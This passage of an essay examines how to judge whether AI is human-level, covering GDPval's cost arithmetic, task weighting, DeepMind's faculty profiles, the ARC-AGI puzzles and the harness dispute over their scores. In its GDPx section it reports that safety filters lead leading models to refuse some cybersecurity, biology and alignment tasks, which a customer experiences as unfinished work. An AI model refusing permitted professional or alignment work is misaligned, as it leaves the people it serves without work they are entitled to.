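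They also show why an employer might put up with a great many failures. In the simplest arrangement that Patwardhan and colleagues consider, a professional lets the model try a task, checks the result, and does the job from scratch if the model's work isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time the check takes, w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was about 360 minutes. The professional saved more than 40 minutes per task by using a model that lost most of its comparisons. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5%, and checking its work cost more time than it saved. The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%.

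So usual performance determines much of an AI's value. But the same calculation shows that an AI becomes useful well before it is as good as a professional, so we can't use usefulness to judge when it reaches human level. The calculation also assumes that the professional notices every failure, and it leaves out the damage from a disaster. When experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The win rate counts each of these the same as a minor shortcoming, such as a slightly duller slide deck. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, so we would need to know their rate before counting this figure against the AI.

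GDPval's tasks also differ from a real job in that they come with full instructions and involve no manual work or discussions with colleagues. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high score would show that an AI is as good as professionals at well-specified computer work, which is much less than most economically valuable work.

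OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business customers' use of the company's leading models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 kinds of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Taken at face value, this means GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth, but with only 19 kinds of department, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

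### Who chooses the weights

Changing the weights can change whether System B, the uneven system from the earlier example, meets this standard. Suppose its five tasks make up a job. The tasks could be weighted equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by what people earn from them. The hours and earnings here are invented.

| | Equal weights | Weights by hours | Weights by earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
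| Task 1 (B scores 180) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Task 2 (160) | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Task 3 (150) | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Task 4 (120) | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Task 5 (20) | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| System B's mean | 126 | 93 | 144 |
| System A's mean | 105 | 105 | 105 |

System B is far better than people when tasks are weighted by earnings and worse when they are weighted by hours. System A scores 105 on everything, so its average is 105 under any weighting, and it beats B only in the hours column. In that column, B's mean is below 100, but B outperforms people at tasks that fill 60% of their time. It would therefore fail a standard based on the mean but pass one based on "most" of the work. OpenAI's charter seems to use the second standard.

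Reweighting the tasks does not always change the verdict. If task 5 counts for less than 20%, B passes whatever the other weights are, because its next-worst score is 120. If task 5 counts for more than half, B fails even if all the remaining weight goes to its best task. People who disagree about the exact weights may therefore still agree on the verdict, and anyone who publishes an average could report how much the weights would have to change to reverse it.

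If critics could choose any weights, they would put all the weight on the AI's weakest task, and its mean score would equal its minimum. An AI therefore has a mean of at least 100 under every weighting only if its minimum is at least 100, which is the adversarial standard. So on a fixed list of tasks, the two camps disagree about how much weight a critic may put on a single task.

Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by their complexity, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem because complexity depends on the reference machine. If switching machines makes the description of one environment ten bits shorter, that environment's weight increases by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter argue that the differences between reasonable machines are small, but someone still has to decide which machines are reasonable.

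The choices are easier to see in GDPval. Its 220 tasks include five from each occupation, so every occupation counts equally, however many people work in it. GDPval excludes occupations in which less than 60% of the work is digital. The rule is based on government statistics, so it would be hard to accuse OpenAI of picking individual occupations to flatter its models, but it leaves out the work that a chatbot obviously can't do.

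In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn back their cost, so their test covers 11 of these, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. When the test was released in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. The same model scores 73.5% on a set of long tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Neither score compares the model with people, and the tests are also marked differently, so the gap can't be attributed to task choice alone. The gap still shows that calling a model "good at professional work" means little unless the work is specified.

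Even when people agree on the tasks, they can dispute the scoring. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. But safety filters stop both models from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and each refusal lowers the score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) therefore published a second ranking that drops those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and said that one could argue for either ranking as the correct one. A refusal is a failure for a customer who needs the work done, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so counting it as zero may understate how close the AI is to human level.

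## The case against a single human-level line

The adversarial and typical-performance standards both reduce an AI's scores on many tasks to a yes or a no. Some researchers reject both standards because this discards the useful information. If one AI is superb at mathematics and poor at reading diagrams, and another is the reverse, we learn very little about either by calling it "human-level". These researchers would instead report the scores or name particular abilities.

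### Definitions that come true at different times

Toner makes the simplest version of the argument. Definitions of AGI have long differed on whether an AI must match people or beat them, at all tasks or only most, and on whether what matters is useful work or the ability to learn. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could meet some definitions years before others.

Toner compares the concept of human-level AI to a cloud, which is a good enough landmark from a distance. But today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. One speaker may mean OpenAI's o3 with tools while another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and neither notices the difference. Toner thinks this is starting to make it harder for people to plan together for very advanced AI.

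She suggests naming the event that one expects to change the world, such as AI fully automating AI research, becoming as adaptable as people, or no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips. For systems far beyond today's, she accepts "superintelligence", though she admits that it is another cloud, still far away.

These milestones are lines too, so two people could argue about whether an AI is "as adaptable as humans" just as they now argue about AGI, one citing its average performance and the other its worst failure. Toner's argument therefore supports several well-labelled lines more than it supports having none.

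### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks and the conditions. Majumdar writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B):

- A is the AI, or agent.
- T is the set of tasks.
- μ (mu) is the distribution, which gives each task its weight.
- Π (capital pi) is the rule for scoring performance.
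- B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.

For a given choice of T, μ, Π and B, an agent is AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a threshold score on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the allowed failure rate. Other axioms require it to adapt to a task with limited practice, benefit from experience on earlier tasks, combine skills and judge its own chances of success.

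Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, and puts all the weight first on the first task and then on the second. System B, which passed or failed depending on the weights, is a milder case. The budget also matters, since Astra scored differently on the same ARC puzzles under different budgets.

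Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can overturn a verdict, but the proof shows less. It gives a failed task more weight than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, by weight, and an AI fails on 1%. To overturn the verdict, a critic would have to move about 4% of the total weight onto tasks the AI fails. A tiny change is enough only if the AI is right at the limit.

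All of this assumes that the right test is distributional. Majumdar sets aside the worst-case standard for two reasons: no agent can guarantee success on every task in a rich enough set, and a critic can drag down any agent's minimum score by adding one task designed to make it fail. Legg answers the first by including only tasks that people can typically do, so success at each is possible. As for the second, the purpose of his search is to find tasks the agent fails. Another of Majumdar's theorems also supports Legg's standard, since it implies that on a finite list of tasks, an agent whose lowest score is high enough has a high enough average under every distribution. A weaker claim remains, which is that every verdict depends on the set of tasks, and a verdict based on an average also depends on their weights.

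Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no computer program could examine any agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent is AGI, even with the tasks, weights, scoring and budget all fixed. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs' behaviour. It assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and that some agents pass while others fail. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas these agents must stop when their budget runs out. If the list of tasks is finite, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them. Where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible agent, but testers need good evidence about one particular agent.

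Majumdar concludes that timelines for AGI are "category errors". That is a fair criticism of someone who predicts AGI by 2030 without specifying any tasks or test, but it is less fair to Legg, who at least outlined both when he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) challenges the comparison with humans by arguing that people are specialists, very good at what mattered for survival and hopeless at most other things. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. On the paper's view, people are bad at chess, Carlsen is much less bad than the rest of us, and we miss this because we compare ourselves with each other.

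Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of thought in December 2025. Hassabis wrote on X that Yann LeCun, one of the four researchers, was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every environment a computer can describe. Hassabis and Musk hold that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

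Both sides could be right, since they assume different amounts of time and memory. Neither position has much bearing on whether an AI is human-level, because even if people can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks, the AI has to match them only on that fraction. The four researchers expect the complaint that they are arguing about a word. They answer that a mistaken idea of generality encourages the field to imitate people and neglect valuable tasks that no person can do. That may be a good reason to choose another goal for AI research, but it doesn't show that drawing a human-level line is impossible.

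Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, not by a checklist of skills, because the list would never end. They expect specialized systems to perform better, since an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each worse than one built for that task.

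Speed of learning is an attractive measure because, as Chollet argued, a developer can't prepare a system for everything it might have to learn. But "any task" is a very strong condition, since a single task that people do and the AI can never learn to do better than they do would refute the claim. This is the adversarial standard applied to learning, and it is stricter than Legg's. Somebody also has to choose the tasks on which to time the AI and decide how well it must do them before they count as learned. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what counts as useful for tasks beyond human ability.

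### Ten faculties instead of one verdict

The most developed alternative comes from Google DeepMind. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Ryan Burnell, Shane Legg and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties and propose reporting an AI's standing on each.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in text, images and sound |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
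| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain |
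| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

The researchers drew the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which have examined human thought through experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The first eight faculties are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition each combine several of them. An appendix splits the faculties into narrower abilities, such as visual counting. The list covers only what a system can do, not how, so it should suit any design. The researchers call it a starting point and expect that some human processes won't matter for machines.

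Their comparison with people has three steps. Testers first give the AI many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that it can't have trained on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. The tools need to match because if an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching more than its memory.

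The framework doesn't entirely remove the human-level line. The DeepMind researchers write that an AI behind people on even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence", and they highlight the profile of a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. That is a worst-case rule across faculties, though it combines scores within each one. It is also a hard test for a person to pass. If scores on different faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If the scores were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in 11.

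*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* shows profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the faculties on its list lacked good tests. When Google announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Results were due on 1 June.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning that psychologists had already run on people. It measured the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best models reached 0.59 on text and 0.43 on video, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 between two halves of the human sample. This measures similarity to people rather than ability, so an AI with better judgement than most people could score badly. Many of the questions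 have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) came closer to a profile of ability. They had two AI models rate how heavily each of almost 20,000 test questions drew on 18 capabilities, and then estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from the questions each got right. All six had similar profiles, with high scores for factual knowledge, language and social cognition and low scores for planning and for reasoning about actions and objects. The researchers haven't yet profiled people in the same way, and a given level on one capability isn't equivalent to the same level on another. A low score for planning therefore doesn't show that an AI plans worse than a person.

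### When somebody needs a yes or no

A profile is not much help to somebody who has to make a single decision. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with certain projects that come close to AGI, and a contract might give one company rights to another's technology only until AGI arrives, so someone must decide whether it has. The public wants an answer too. Even the lab that proposed the profile still uses the single term "AGI". Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika introduce the DeepMind Institute on its website with the words "As we near AGI".

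But a yes-or-no decision doesn't have to be about general ability. A driving examiner passes or fails people on driving alone, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks can likewise set a threshold for the ability to carry them out. The need for such decisions is a good reason to have thresholds, but it only weakly supports having a single one called "human-level".

Anyone who bases a decision on several abilities still has to choose how to combine them. Prunty and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable setting that ranges from an ordinary average to the lowest score. They chose the geometric mean, which falls between the two and penalises weaknesses more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, System B's ordinary average was 126 and its minimum was 20. Its geometric mean would be 101, so it would only just reach human level. The profile doesn't determine how to combine the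 scores, but it lets readers see how that choice affects the result.

A profile also depends on who drew up the list. *A Definition of AGI* uses a different theory of human cognition and lists ten different domains. The DeepMind researchers leave response speed out of their ten, though they want testers to measure it separately. Prunty and colleagues had to drop two of their 18 capabilities, attention and remembering to carry out a plan, because the two AI models disagreed about which questions required them. Gaps like these can be hard to spot in a finished chart. The AGI Society acknowledged that its September comparison relied on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

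The hardest objection is that a list of capabilities can't reveal a failure nobody thought to test for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) grants that such lists are useful for diagnosis but warns that they are never complete, and that a collection of narrow abilities may not add up to general intelligence. Even a failure that is on the list can have little effect on the score. Legg's example of counting the lines that meet at a point would come under visual counting, but one bad result among dozens of perception tasks would hardly change the perception score. Testers could fix that by publishing the lowest result within each faculty beside the overall score. But a failure that belongs to no faculty would stay hidden until somebody came across it or looked for it.

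## How long puzzles that people solve and AI fails have lasted: ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the longest-running public attempt to apply the adversarial standard. Since 2019 he and his colleagues have published three versions, each made of tasks that ordinary people could solve and the AI of the day could not. In the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. When AI closes the gap that one version exposed, the designers look for remaining gaps and build the next version around them. They search a much narrower range of tasks than Legg's team would, because they use only abstract puzzles on coloured grids.

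### From grids to games

In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A very easy rule might be to fill in every closed loop. Version 2 kept this format but used rules with several steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People need about 30 seconds on average for a version 1 task and about 300 seconds for a version 2 task.

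Version 3 consists of games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. Human testers received the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. One game, tu93, is a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols, which players discover only by making moves. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

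### How the designers keep tasks new

The puzzles are meant to test learning, so the designers try to make all prior knowledge useless except what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have without being taught. It includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

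Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. ARC Prize considers two games probably too similar if a 100-line program can solve each one and a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both. The designers also ran random players through the levels, and wanted them to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They are more lenient about opening levels; for example, random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

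The designers took more care this time because they believe developers had trained their models on something very close to versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. ARC Prize kept the official test tasks hidden, but the public tasks resembled them closely. A developer could have a model generate similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, and repeat this millions of times. ARC Prize found a hint of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2. ARC's data files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt didn't mention ARC or this code, but the model used the code correctly in its reasoning. This suggests that Gemini had been trained on a good deal of ARC data, though not that the data included the hidden tasks.

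For version 3, ARC Prize therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

### The scores so far

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by having a computer try combinations of hand-written operations. By the 2024 contest, systems that kept training during the test had reached 53.5%, though ARC Prize (2024) reported the year's record as 55.5%. Large language models scored far lower, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

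The same statement announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public version 1 tasks. ARC Prize was already preparing version 2, which it promised would be easy for people and harder for AI. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on version 2.

A team from the chipmaker Nvidia won that year's contest with a score of 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden version 2 tasks, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

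Chen's result is little evidence of whether any AI is human-level, since contest entries are built for these puzzles. Faisal also mentions a model that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for version 2 with only 76 million parameters, probably thousands of times fewer than a leading language model has. This supports Chollet's old argument that a system can be skilled at a known kind of task without much general intelligence.

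ARC Prize (2026) tested four leading models when it launched version 3 on 25 March. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. By September, ARC Prize had begun testing models in two harnesses, so GPT-6 Astra that month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November each received two very different scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
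| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### How long each version lasted

There is no official date on which a version of ARC-AGI counts as solved. The contest has required a score of 85% on the grid puzzles for its Grand Prize, so that is a reasonable threshold for all three versions.

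| Version | Launched | Score of 85% or more | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | December 2024, o3 with extra computing | 61 months |
| 2 | March 2025 | December 2026, Chen's contest entry | At most 21 months |
| 3, provider adapter | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | Just over 5 months |
| 3, standard harness | March 2026 | Not by 4 December 2026 | More than 8 months |

The time for version 2 is a maximum because contest entries can spend only about $50 on computing for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Models without that limit did well much sooner. The technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2, run with software from the company Poetiq, reached 75%, though not on the official hidden tasks.

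The pattern doesn't depend much on which score is used as the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 probably less than one year, and version 3 just over five months, even in the standard harness.

It would still be unwise to extrapolate that version 4 will last six weeks. There have been only three versions, in two formats, and the effort people put into beating them has grown. In 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000, while 8,466 teams entered in 2026, when prizes totaled $2 million. The later versions may have been beaten faster partly because many more people were trying.

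### What a version 3 score measures

A version 3 score depends on how many moves the AI makes as well as on whether it wins. For each level that the AI finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions people needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. The human figure comes from a middling first-time player among those who finished the level. Suppose that player took 10 actions:

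- An AI that takes 10 actions scores (10/10)² = 100%.
- An AI that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%.
- An AI that takes 50 scores (10/50)² = 4%.

Official runs stop at five times the human number of actions, so an AI that finishes a level scores at least about 4% on it. Each level's score is capped at 115%, so one lucky shortcut can't raise the average much.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. An AI that plays the first four levels as efficiently as people but can't finish the fifth scores 10/15, or 66.7%. An AI that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The final score is the average over all the games.

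An average can hide weak games, but a mean close enough to the maximum guarantees a high minimum on the games tested. GPT-6 Astra averaged 99.9% over 55 hidden games, none of which can score more than 100%, so its worst game must have scored about 92% or better, even allowing for rounding. Missing the last level would have capped a five-level game at 66.7% and a ten-level game at 82%, so Astra must have finished essentially every level of every game.

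ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra and people took on each level, using a run at a different reasoning setting that scored 98.6%. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Someone who applied the adversarial standard to efficiency as well as completion could still cite the remaining 4%, where Astra did no better than people.

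The score counts only actions in the game, so an AI can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra needed less experience than people to learn these games but cost about 20 times as much, so it met ARC Prize's requirement to learn as efficiently as people only if efficiency is measured in moves rather than money.

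### The harness dispute

Before September, ARC Prize tested models in only one official harness, and OpenAI thought that this made its models look much worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared in late July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. It blamed two features of the harness:

- After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written, but not the thinking behind them.
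- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A single picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so only about 40 of them would fit, and a game can last for hundreds of moves.

OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and replacing the dropped messages with summaries, a process it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six. ARC Prize's later provider adapter works in much the same way, but its standard harness still leaves the model to choose what to write down and keep.

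*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what has happened in the game, and plan its moves inside the program. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and two Claude models together reached 99%. Sol had therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games, depending on the software around it.

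The Schema scores are the least reliable of these. Zeng and colleagues reported their own results, on the easier public games, which anyone can study. They also gave the system a second try at any game on which it scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher score. A second try helps even without those changes. A model that wins a game half the time will win at least one of two tries 75% of the time. A high public score can also mean very little, since ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made.

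ARC Prize's main argument for a bare harness is that a clever one measures the intelligence of the people who built it. It believes a future AGI will not need outsiders to prepare it for each new kind of task. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. The results were extremely uneven. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers were given, so the Duke harness seems to have carried over to at least one new game.

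ARC Prize also had direct evidence of poor reasoning. It studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced their failures to three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI followed ARC Prize's example and read through Sol's runs. Sol did not look very bright either, but OpenAI concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness. Reading the runs can't settle which of them was right, because a model that loses its train of thought after every move will make reasoning errors. Changing the harness would show which errors go away.

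The human tests support OpenAI's position on this point. ARC Prize's human testers had no notebook, but they kept their memories between moves. The standard harness lets the AI take notes but wipes its memory after each move. ARC Prize may be right that an AGI should be able to decide what to write down, but the human testers didn't need that skill to solve the games. The two settings also contain no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so they are part of the AI in a way that Schema's instructions are not.

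The setup explains only part of the low scores. With both settings on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harder private games in the standard harness, without the settings OpenAI had asked for. Sol lacked some ability that Astra had, and the harness exaggerated the difference.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also complicate OpenAI's explanation. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but were at least 96.7% at every setting with the provider adapter. Even at the "none" setting, where there should be little private reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping a usable record of the game may therefore matter as much as keeping the reasoning. The harness *PRO-LONG* (2026), which is built on that idea, saves every move in a log that the model can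 search with code. It came within two to four points of the best earlier harnesses at roughly a fifth of the cost.

By September, Astra was also doing unprompted some of what Schema's designers had told their models to do. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. When ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, it built its own tools, including separate programs for the maze, the guards and the patrols in tu93. ARC Prize had predicted in the spring that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. This had already happened once, when step-by-step reasoning went from a prompting technique to a part of OpenAI's o1.

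ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter score is the better guide for the adversarial standard, because a model that wins a game with its ordinary settings is capable of winning it.

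### A closing gap or a moving one

If AI is running out of simple things it can't do, each new gap should be harder to find and quicker to close. The falling time that each version has lasted fits this, and so does a failed prediction. Before launching version 3, ARC Prize expected that AI might learn to win the games but still need many more moves than people. Instead, models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The designers have also had to set tasks that take people longer. People needed half a minute for a typical version 1 task and five minutes for a version 2 task, and a typical successful attempt at a version 3 game took eight minutes.

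But the gap between people and AI may be moving rather than closing. ARC Prize calls it "definitionally a moving target". In December 2024 o3 scored up to 87.5% on version 1. Five months later it scored 3% on version 2, which had the same format and drew on the same core knowledge. Version 2 was harder for people too, but not by nearly as much. What o3 had learned from version 1 was evidently much narrower than the general ability the puzzles were supposed to measure. Leading models then started near zero again on version 3.

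Those low starting scores are weaker evidence than they look, because ARC Prize is unlikely to launch a version that current models can already solve. The designers have much less control over how long a version lasts, but that time mostly measures how quickly developers can close a gap once it has been pointed out to them. Even when a gap closes in five months, we can infer little about how many others remain undiscovered.

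The record supports the claim that AI now catches up quickly on puzzles of this kind, but it can't show that few gaps remain. The number of promising ideas that designers discard because AI can already solve them would be better evidence. For version 3, ARC Prize has reported that it tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135, but it hasn't reported how many it discarded because AI could solve them. If designers had to discard most ideas for version 4 because existing models solved them immediately, that would be a good sign that the gap is closing.

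ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a new idea. This may be hard to combine with the rule that has made the series useful so far, that ordinary people can solve every task. Few people invent anything important, and AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do since 1859. If version 4 requires small inventions that most people manage, such as improvising a tool or making up a game, it will still test the adversarial standard as Legg understands it. If it requires discoveries that only a few people could make, it will be closer to Hassabis's test of coming up with general relativity, and an AI could fail it while doing everything that people typically do.

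Scoring will also be harder, because whether an idea is new and good is usually a matter of judgement. In the first three versions, a computer can check whether the grid is right or the level is won, which is why Kamradt could call ARC Prize's claim falsifiable.

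## What a failure found on purpose proves

AI systems at first score low on new versions of ARC-AGI partly because the designers choose puzzles that current AI can't solve. A test whose makers look for failures can prove that an AI fails at something people can do, but the AI's score depends on how the makers searched as well as on how good the AI is.

### How to search for failures

One way to find failures on purpose is to have people write questions against a live model. Researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina did this in 2019 for a language test called Adversarial NLI, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither. A writer received a passage and one of those three answers, and wrote a statement for which that answer was correct. If the model answered correctly, the writer tried again. If it answered wrongly,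 other people checked the writer's answer. The researchers then trained a stronger model and started again, for three rounds in all. Facebook's website Dynabench, which opened in 2020, applied the method to other language tasks.

The adversarial standard depends on other people checking the writers' statements, because writers could otherwise beat the model with statements so ambiguous that people would disagree about them too.

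Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, instead used models to filter questions submitted by experts, and the organisers kept those that the leading models of the time got wrong. *SCOPE* (2025) describes the result as 2,500 questions, in fields from topology to linguistics, that are hard even for experts. The exam is a poor source of counterexamples for Legg's test because most people couldn't answer the questions either, so an AI that misses them has not failed at anything people typically do.

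Models can also do the searching. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model act as a scientist and propose tasks for another model or a copy of itself. A model also scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with people's. The method found thousands of abilities and some surprising failures in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It closely resembles the "teacher" program that Chollet suggested in 2019.

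This approach has a weakness, because the searcher may share the blind spots of the model it is testing. A model that can't tell when it has miscounted the lines in a diagram may never set a counting task, or may mark the wrong answer as right. Lu and colleagues used a comparison with people to check the scoring of tasks the model had proposed, but that doesn't reveal the tasks it missed. One remedy is to search a space of situations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) does this for game-playing programs, using a method called MADRID to search for varied game situations in which a program plays badly. The method works with any design of program and doesn't require training an opponent.

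### Why the score can be zero

Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 candidate questions correctly and misses the other 500. If testers make an exam from those 500, the model scores 0% on it.

That score shows that the model got at least 500 questions of this kind wrong. If people can answer them, the claim that it has no such failures is false. Developers can also use the exam to see whether their next model does better. But the score doesn't measure how often the model fails, because it would be 0% whether the testers had found their 500 questions among 10,000 candidates or among ten million.

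Comparisons on such an exam are also unfair. A person who also gets 95% of the candidates right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would score about 95% on the exam and look far better than the model, although the two are equally good. An exam made from the person's mistakes would give the opposite result.

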